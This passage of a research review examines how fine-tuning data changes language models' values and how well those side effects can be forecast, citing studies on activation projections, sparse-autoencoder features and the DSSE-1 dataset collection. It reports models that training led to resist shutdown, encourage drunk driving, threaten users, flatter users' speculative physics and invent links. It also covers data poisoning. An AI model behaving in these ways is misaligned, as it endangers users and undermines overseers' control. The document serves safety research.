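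$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behaviour, so it can be compared directly with the rate after real fine-tuning.

The main test used four datasets, each of which instils a preference for a target that the text never openly mentions. People and language models had screened the examples, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of the four preferences. The table shows the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite.

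| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. A control run explains much of the fourth forecast's error. Fine-tuning on neutral data cut the rate for New York City to 0.8 per cent, so nearly all of the fall came from fine-tuning itself. The method could not predict this general effect. Compared with the control run, the New York data raised the rate by 2.6 points.

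Another problem is how Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result for each dataset. In the two cases where they print results for a range of strengths, the reported forecast is the highest rate, not the one closest to the outcome. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so if they always reported the highest rate, the method could never have predicted a decline.

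They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on each of four datasets, two of harmless Alpaca instructions and two of code. The rate was 40.75 per cent before training and rose after all four, as forecast. But the two Alpaca sets had the highest forecasts (47.3 and 52.1 per cent) and the lowest outcomes (41.9 and 44.9), while the code sets had forecasts of about 45 per cent and outcomes of 45.4 and 47.9. For the Alpaca examples that discussed safety, subtracting the average raised the rate of unsafe answers as much as adding it did. Subtracting it should have lowered the rate if the average pointed towards unsafe behaviour.

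The method takes about 450 seconds of computing for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. Its reliability is hard to judge from a handful of datasets. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* provides 6,575 datasets with measured side effects that researchers could use to test it.

### Forecasting a full value ranking

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* attempts a much broader forecast of how SFT or DPO would change a model's whole ranking of 265 values. The ranking comes from thousands of requests that each set two of these values against each other.

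They obtained a direction for each value from the example responses in the ranking test, then averaged the dataset's projections along each of the 265 directions. They ranked the values by these averages, with the highest predicted to gain most. After training, they calculated the rank correlation between this predicted order and the order of the actual changes, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

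They tried three ways of representing the data. The first used activations, as in the recipe above. The second used the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, which is closer to the update that training makes. The third used text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model as a baseline, because these contain no information about the model being trained. If forecasts from embeddings are equally accurate, the model's internal representations are not needed.

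The tests covered Olmo 3 7B at several stages of its training and after further training on WildChat, HH-RLHF and a dataset of buggy code. They also included versions of Llama 8B trained on finance, medicine and sports data known to cause emergent misalignment. Every model's ranking changed, even when the dataset was narrow.

The clearest published figure is for Olmo 3's DPO stage. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between the forecast and actual value changes. In their later, longer study, most correlations were positive across methods and models, and activations gave the most consistent results.

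Activations predicted value changes better than embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. A plausible reason is that a broad SFT dataset expresses many of its values openly in the text, where any good embedding can pick them up. The buggy code dataset, however, lowered some safety-related values in Olmo 3 even though its prompts are embedded as ordinary programming requests. The embedding forecast failed there, while the activation forecast correlated moderately with the actual changes. Activations reflect what Olmo 3 associates with faulty code, which is presumably what matters when the data's subject is unrelated to the values that change.

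The forecasts failed for three of the training runs. Two were Olmo 3's own SFT stages, on reasoning examples and on ordinary instructions. This gap is serious because instruction SFT was one of the two stages that changed Olmo's values most. The researchers suggest that the model's own responses are a poor baseline when SFT starts from a base model or is strong enough to overwrite much of the model's behavior. The third failure was DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. The forecasting method compares the chosen responses only with the rejected ones, not with what Olmo would have written, so it wrongly predicted a safer model.

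### Why one per cent of the data was enough

The researchers got similar and stable forecasts from only 1 per cent of each dataset. We would expect this if a dataset's values are spread thinly across all of it. Olmo 3's preference data has about 260,000 pairs, so 1 per cent is about 2,600. If the projections of single pairs had a standard deviation of 1 (an invented figure), the average over 2,600 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.02.

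A small sample is worse for finding habits that depend on a few examples. In Tülu 3, a couple of hundred examples about the model's identity were enough to make it claim that its own developer had built other companies' models. A 1 per cent sample of the data would contain about two of these examples, too few to visibly affect an average.

Two further experiments tested whether the average is the right measure. Training Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than training on all of WildChat, even though it saw fewer examples. Likewise, DPO on the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs made it less safe than DPO on the full set. This suggests that examples pushing in opposite directions offset each other, as they do in an average. But when training used only the half that opposed the overall change, the values moved less and the forecasts got worse. The change evidently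 also depends on how strongly and consistently the examples express a value, which the average doesn't capture.

### One broad factor may explain most of the success

A method could reach a correlation of 0.741 over 265 values without detecting much of what a dataset teaches. Many values rise and fall with a model's readiness to refuse, so a method that detects only that refusals will become rarer would still put dozens of values in roughly the right order. Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the change during DPO came from fewer refusals, and that their method was probably detecting just this.

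A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Let $r_{fc}$ be the correlation between the forecast and the actual change, $r_{fs}$ the correlation between the forecast and each value's link to refusal, and $r_{cs}$ the correlation between the actual change and that link. The correlation that remains after removing the link to refusal is

$$r_{fc \cdot s} = \frac{r_{fc} - r_{fs}\,r_{cs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fs}^2)(1-r_{cs}^2)}}$$

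The real value of $r_{fc}$ is 0.741. If the other two correlations were 0.80 and 0.85, which are invented figures, the result would be about 0.19, and the method would predict very little about which values change for reasons other than refusal.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares its forecasts of value changes with a ranking based only on each value's link to refusal. The forecasts sometimes did better, even though the comparison put them at a disadvantage. They had to predict the direction of change, while the ranking needs someone to supply it afterwards, because a value's link to refusal doesn't show whether a given dataset will make refusals more or less common.

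The researchers found that the value directions differ mostly along a few dimensions, including one that runs from safe to unsafe and another from emotion to logic. Forecasts that used only the main dimensions sometimes did slightly better than forecasts that used the full directions. The finance, medicine and sports datasets all pointed the same way along the safe-unsafe and emotion-logic dimensions, despite their different subjects, and the three resulting models had similar value rankings.

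The forecasts can still be useful, since a developer would want to know beforehand that a preference dataset will make a model less cautious. But a test of refusals alone might reveal that just as well, and a correct forecast that "luxury" will rise may only mean that the model will decline fewer requests.

The researchers themselves call their results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

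### The order of changes does not give their size

The rank correlation between projections and value changes can be 1 whether the changes are small or large. Suppose the recipe gives thrift an average projection of 0.7, tradition 0.2 and adventure −0.3. After training, their strengths in the ranking might change by 0.07, 0.02 and −0.03, which no user would notice, or by 3.5, 1.0 and −1.5, which would transform the model's answers.

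The average also leaves out much of what determines the size of the value change. It doesn't account for the learning rate, the number of training steps or, for DPO, $\beta$. It doesn't grow with the amount of data either, even though Olmo's values changed more after DPO on the full preference dataset than on 16,000 pairs from it.

Swapping the labels on those 16,000 pairs reverses the sign of every projection, so the method predicts a change equal and opposite to the original. But the swapped pairs moved the already cautious model further than the original pairs did, a difference that a projection along a straight line can't represent. The changes from the original pairs were also harder to predict.

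The study's forecasts also did not predict that the Llama models trained on finance, medicine and sports data would become openly misaligned. A mild loss of caution and a severe one can produce the same ranking. The obvious way to estimate the size of a change is to calibrate the projections against earlier training runs, as Chen and colleagues did, but a developer then has to do those runs first and assume that the new dataset will behave like the old ones.

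### Preference data described by interpretable features

All the methods so far need someone to decide which values or behaviours to test. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) identified them from the data instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as bold text, a refusal or a discussion of scripture.

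They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data, trained the autoencoder, and grouped features that tend to occur together. For preference pair $i$ and feature group $R_m$, they calculated

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>\tau]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>\tau]\right)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are how often feature $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. If a group has four features and three appear only in the chosen response, while the fourth appears in both, the score is 0.75. Bhalla and colleagues then compared the average score for one kind of pair with the average for all other pairs. This removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen responses having more active features because they are longer.

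Next, they trained the model on Olmo 3's preference data with DPO and compared its answers with those of the SFT model. Across the whole dataset, the forecasts explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For forecasts about a particular kind of prompt, $R^2$ was 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt each make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.741 for value rankings. The features include formatting and stock phrases, which DPO probably teaches very reliably. The test prompts also came from the preference dataset, while the value ranking uses requests from other sources. The result is good evidence that a model learns features that are more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, at least on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence about how the model will weigh its values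 in situations the data doesn't cover.

The features indicated that parts of the dataset reward complying with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer of them after DPO, as forecast. The same happened in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO than after SFT, so the change is again partly a general decline in refusals.

The forecasts for particular prompts are harder to explain by refusal. They indicated that DPO would make the model more flattering about users' speculative physics, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more likely to add links on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased, and the links were almost always invented. DPO made little difference on general tests of sycophancy, so a developer who relied on those tests would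 have missed the increase in flattery about physics. Ai2 says one purpose of this work is to find shifts that nobody had thought to look for.

Predicting a change did not always make it possible to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the training to counteract the four behaviours, but only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. The model still wrote more questionable fan fiction after they filtered out the pairs that matched a list of patterns. They had more success with refusals of harmful requests, by subtracting a multiple of a feature-based score from the reward. This could raise refusals above the SFT level, whereas filtering can only remove what the data would have taught.

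### Predicting how training on one value affects the others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and tried to predict the effect on other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. For 49 of these, they trained four Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models with DPO on 4,000 preference pairs per value, and separately with SFT on 5,000 synthetic examples per value.

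They tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If $s$ is the model's score for value 2 before training on value 1, and $s'$ is its score afterwards, the effect is

$$G(1,2) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{s'-s}{1-s} & \text{if } s' \ge s\\[2ex] \dfrac{s'-s}{s} & \text{if } s' < s\end{cases}$$

If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap and $G$ is 0.25. If it falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its support and $G$ is −0.25. Training on a value closed 26 to 42 per cent of that value's own gap, depending on the model and method.

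Liu and colleagues predicted the effects on other values by calculating how similar each pair of values is. Persona vectors and gradients, both taken from inside the model, gave the best predictions, with an average rank correlation of up to 0.45. Text embeddings of the values' definitions reached only 0.05, which suggests that two values can have similar definitions and still have quite different effects in training.

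The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 overstates what activations add, because much of it comes from using examples of behaviour. When the researchers embedded answers for and against a value instead of its definition, the same embedding model did much better, though still not as well as activations.

The best possible score for this kind of method is about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. An earlier pilot, described in *may research note*, found a correlation of about 0.32 with nine prohibitions and one Olmo 2 model.

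Liu and colleagues also calculated the directions from the DPO pairs instead of generic examples of each value. The persona-vector forecasts improved only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the gradient forecasts got clearly worse. So anyone using the method needs to know which value a dataset teaches, but calculating the directions from the dataset itself helps little. This makes the method more useful to a developer who is deciding which values to train than to one who has a mixed dataset and doesn't know which values are in it. The study of Olmo's ranking was meant to address the second situation.

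The directions also helped predict whether a model would keep to its values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 sets of six values and tested whether each resulting model kept to its values after an earlier reply in the conversation had violated one. Models whose values had more similar persona vectors kept to them more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' definitions didn't predict this reliably (0.12).

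However, a trial run on another model predicts value changes far better than any of these representations. With the same training method, the effects of training on one value correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between different models. The results for Olmo 3 7B after DPO correlated at 0.93 with those for the 32-billion-parameter version. A developer who can train a small model on the same data should therefore learn more from that than from value directions, which are mainly useful when there are too many candidate datasets to try.

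The trial run has to use the same training method the developer plans for the real run. Even within the same model, the effects of DPO and SFT correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69. The datasets for the two methods also differed, so the method may not be the only cause. A forecast based on the similarity of two values doesn't account for the training method or the dataset, so it would be much the same whichever method the developer chose.

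## Predicting value changes by reading the dataset

Forecasting from activations requires access to a model's internals, and a trial run takes computing time. A developer who could predict a side effect by reading the data would need neither. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how well people and language models can do this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent in one study and no better than chance in the other, largely because the questions differed.

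### Thousands of datasets with unexpected effects

Only dozens of earlier examples of surprising side effects exist, such as the insecure code and the old bird names. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, which researchers at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley published in November 2026, adds 6,575 more, all produced by an automated search. The collection, DSSE-1, covers eight behaviours. Four concern safety: recommending self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The other four are answering like someone from the 19th century, becoming distressed under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

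Each dataset has about 150 prompts with responses. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each one and asked it 75 to 96 questions designed to bring out the target behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 1. They kept a dataset if the fine-tuned model's average score was above the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original model and at least three answers showed some sign of the behaviour.

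In one dataset, users ask what to cook with a leftover chicken or why we carry the one in addition, and the responses are friendly and practical. A model trained on it told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home". Its average score for encouraging drunk driving was 0.22, up from 0.10 before training. The reassuring tone of some of the cooking advice may have carried over to questions about driving, but the researchers did not test this.

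Each dataset has one score for how natural it looks and another for how surprising its effect is. To measure naturalness, GPT-5.6 Terra compared pairs of datasets and picked the one that looked more like real post-training data. A Bradley-Terry model, also used for the value rankings, turned 16 comparisons per dataset into a rating. Single comparisons were unreliable, as reversing the order changed the winner in 42 per cent of the pairs that had a clear winner in both orders, but the ratings were much steadier. Many datasets scored as high as samples of Tülu 3's SFT data, while the insecure code scored far lower.

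Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read a dataset and picked which of the eight behaviours it causes. The dataset's surprisingness score is the share of wrong picks. All three models picked the wrong behaviour for 20 per cent of the datasets. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four possible effects without seeing any options. For 19 per cent of the datasets, none of its guesses matched the target behaviour.

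### How well 21 researchers predicted the effects

The study also tested 25 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets. Four researchers failed an attention check, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions. For each dataset, participants saw ten examples, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviours. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset.

The predictions were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, because most datasets cause several behaviours and, on average, about four of the eight options counted as correct. After the predictions were in, the researchers retrained the small model twice on each dataset and accepted the target behaviour or any other behaviour that appeared in both retrained copies.

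| | Any behaviour the dataset causes | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 62.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows the weakness of the more generous scoring. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, so someone who predicted resistance every time without reading the data would have beaten the researchers. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on this kind of data makes the model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving its usual disclaimers. If so, the behaviour depends little on a particular dataset's contents.

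GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the generous scoring than the researchers did. It answered three times per dataset and missed the target in 82 of its 192 answers. In 64 of those 82, it answered "resisting shutdown", and the generous scoring counted 44 of these as correct. Those 44 answers added 23 percentage points to its score, about as much as its whole lead over the researchers under that scoring. The researchers' extra correct answers were spread over seven behaviours.

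When only the target behaviour counts, the model's lead is larger, at 36 points. The model can therefore find clues that people miss. However, its 57 per cent doesn't show how it would do on the whole collection. The authors chose the 64 datasets so that equal numbers had fooled none, one, two or all three of the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, so we would expect it to score near 50 per cent on this selection.

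The researchers' advantage over guessing is small but probably real, because it is 8 or 13 points depending on the scoring, and the 95 per cent intervals are about 14 points wide. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence. They also did better on datasets that the three models had found easy (24 points above chance) than on those that had fooled all three (5 points above). (One sentence in the paper has these two figures the wrong way round.)

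### Transfer to other models and repeated training

A side effect matters less to developers if it appears in only one small model, so the researchers fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, two from the Llama 3.2 family and three larger Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Of the datasets, 72 per cent affected all five models. The share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect the GPT-5.6 models had predicted, but only 53 per cent for datasets whose effect all three had predicted wrongly. Some of the most surprising effects may be flukes of a single training run, which would make them hard to predict and unlikely to appear in other models.

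The transfer test also has no control run and compares each fine-tuned model only with the original. The authors later found that training on random samples of Tülu 3's data was enough to pass the threshold for some behaviours. For an updated collection, DSSE-1.1, they trained 40 models on such samples as controls, and they now require a dataset's score to exceed the controls' average by three standard deviations. The 72 per cent figure predates this change.

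DSSE-1.1 has 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviours, including some closer to political values, such as denying climate change and siding with China. When the small model was retrained on 540 of these datasets, only 66 per cent passed the stricter rule again. Of those that passed, 96 per cent caused at least one other behaviour.

Many of the effects are weak. For example, one dataset is in DSSE-1 because 3 of the model's 96 answers were at least slightly threatening. All the data is synthetic, and 150 examples is far fewer than the roughly two million used for Olmo 3 Instruct. The search also favoured datasets whose effects language models missed, so the collection can't show how often ordinary data has a surprising effect.

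### Predicting whether anything will change

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to the one a developer faces. (This is not the Chen who led the work on persona vectors.) A forecaster receives a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, and gives the probability that fine-tuning will make that failure more common. The more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

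Ten of the datasets have a deliberate flaw, such as confident financial predictions with no mention of uncertainty. Six contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real instruction datasets, and in most of these 16, flawed examples make up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the data. Nearly all the datasets have 1,000 examples.

To establish what really happened, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after fine-tuning, with 20 attempts at each question. One of the four options is always misaligned. A failure mode counts as having emerged if the model picks that option significantly more often after training and the average increase is larger than

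$$\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same model after fine-tuning on the six accurate datasets. The researchers set $K$ for each model so that no more than about 5 per cent of harmless runs would exceed the threshold. Suppose harmless data makes a model choose the sycophantic option 0.5 points more often on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $K$ is 2 (all invented figures). A new dataset would need to add more than 1.3 points to exceed the threshold. The definition includes the control runs that DSSE-1 lacked.

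The main test has 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets held back from training. The failure mode occurred in 95 of the 426 questions (22 per cent).

Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts in three ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 22 per cent every time would score 0.17. AUROC is the chance that a case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that are correct when the failure emerges in half the cases.

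| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, before fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| Frontier models reading 100 training examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model trained on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| How often each failure mode emerged in earlier runs, without reading the data | 0.71 |
| Three frontier models also shown how weaker models changed | 0.72–0.76 |
| A system that combines a reading of the data with past outcomes | 0.80 |

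Frontier models without extra help were poor forecasters. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5 had 51.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Even the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the cases less accurately than simply ordering them by how often each failure mode had emerged before.

### Why one model did well in one test and badly in the other

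In the DSSE-1 test, every dataset had an effect, and the target was one of eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol had this information and only had to choose the most likely one. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* left out a "none of the above" option because models chose it too often in an early trial. In the forecasting test, most cases had no effect, and the model had to judge whether a change would be large enough to count. It received the rule in words but not the numerical threshold, which would have taken six harmless training runs to calculate.

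The tests also used different data and different target models, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a model can be fairly good at recognising which effect a dataset is most likely to have and poor at judging whether it will have any. A developer first needs to know whether there will be an effect. If the developer has no list of possible failures to check, someone also has to think of the one the dataset would cause.

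### How experience improved the forecasts

Training Inkling on the earlier cases and whether the failure had emerged in each raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68. Training it on its own written reasoning didn't help, but that comparison is unfair because the filter for good reasoning removed most of the cases where a failure had emerged.

The best system split the task into parts. GPT-5 sampled one or two hundred of the 1,000 examples and wrote a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored how consistently the data encouraged each failure mode. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, combined the results:

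$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

The variable $\alpha$ is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs, $\gamma$ is the dataset's score for this failure mode, $B$ is the dataset's highest score for any failure mode, and $b$ is how often the model already chose the misaligned option. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, the probability is 12 per cent. If $\gamma$ and $B$ are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48 per cent.

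The two scores for the data are almost perfectly correlated, and dropping $\gamma$ doesn't make the forecasts worse, so the negative weight on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that encouraging a failure makes it less likely. The large weight on $B$ reflects the same pattern as emergent misalignment.

Reading the data raised the formula's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80. The gain was larger when comparing datasets on a single failure mode, from 0.70 to 0.79. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers as the formula, it ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. It probably had less trouble understanding the text than knowing how often a given kind of flaw leads to a measurable failure. But its probabilities were still poor. Its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than forecasting 22 per cent every time, while the formula scored 0.134.

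Only $b$ depends on the model being trained, so the formula's forecast depends mostly on the dataset. It is similar for every model, even though the same data can affect different models very differently. The formula was also fitted to multiple-choice answers about alignment failures, and nobody has yet shown that this approach can predict changes in political stance or cultural defaults.

### What false alarms would cost

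The best system had a balanced accuracy of 69.7 per cent. If it were right 70 per cent of the time both when a failure will emerge and when it won't, it would correctly predict about 66 of the 95 failures in the 426 test questions. It would also predict about 99 failures that didn't happen, so 60 per cent of its failure predictions would be wrong.

This share depends heavily on how common failures are. If $\pi$ is the proportion of cases in which a failure emerges, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

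$$\frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi)}$$

Many of the test datasets had deliberate flaws, and ordinary data should cause fewer failures. If a failure occurred in only 2 per cent of cases, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct. A developer who checked a harmless dataset for all 16 failure modes would get about five false alarms. Each false alarm could lead to an extra training run, days of staff time or the loss of useful data.

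A developer could choose a different cut-off to suit these costs. If investigating an alarm costs $1,000 and an undetected failure costs $20,000 (again invented figures), it is worth investigating whenever the probability of failure is above 5 per cent, provided that the investigation would find and fix the problem. Using such a cut-off requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. The best system's probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and those of the prompted frontier models by 11 or 12. Even the best system would therefore often put cases on the wrong side of a cut-off as low as 5 per cent.

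### Using the forecasts to remove bad examples

Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to help a language model decide which training examples to delete. In a test where the bad examples were known, the model found 2 per cent of the deliberately poor coding answers without a forecast and 21 per cent with one.

They then applied the method to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat and deleted 24.4 per cent of them. The table compares this with deleting the same number at random. The figures are increases in misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes.

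| Model | All 1,000 conversations | Filtered with forecasts | Same number deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 points | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices in all three models, but random deletion worked better in GPT-4.1. Random deletion also changed each model's result by more than filtering did, so much of the difference between the columns could be due to chance. The researchers treat a change of half a point as too small to matter in practice, and only the reduction in Qwen3.5 4B is clearly larger than that.

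The benefit of filtering was also unclear in conversation. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model talks to the model under test and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Ordinary UltraChat data may contain little to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic examples, filtering reduced misaligned choices by 26 per cent in Qwen3.5 4B and by 59 per cent in Nemotron.

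Correctly predicting that a dataset will instill an unwanted trait may not make the trait easy to prevent. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), which describes the Gemini experiments, reports that deleting suspect examples often leaves the trait in place. A prediction about one dataset may also stop being valid once the developer combines that dataset with others. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a strong effect in another.
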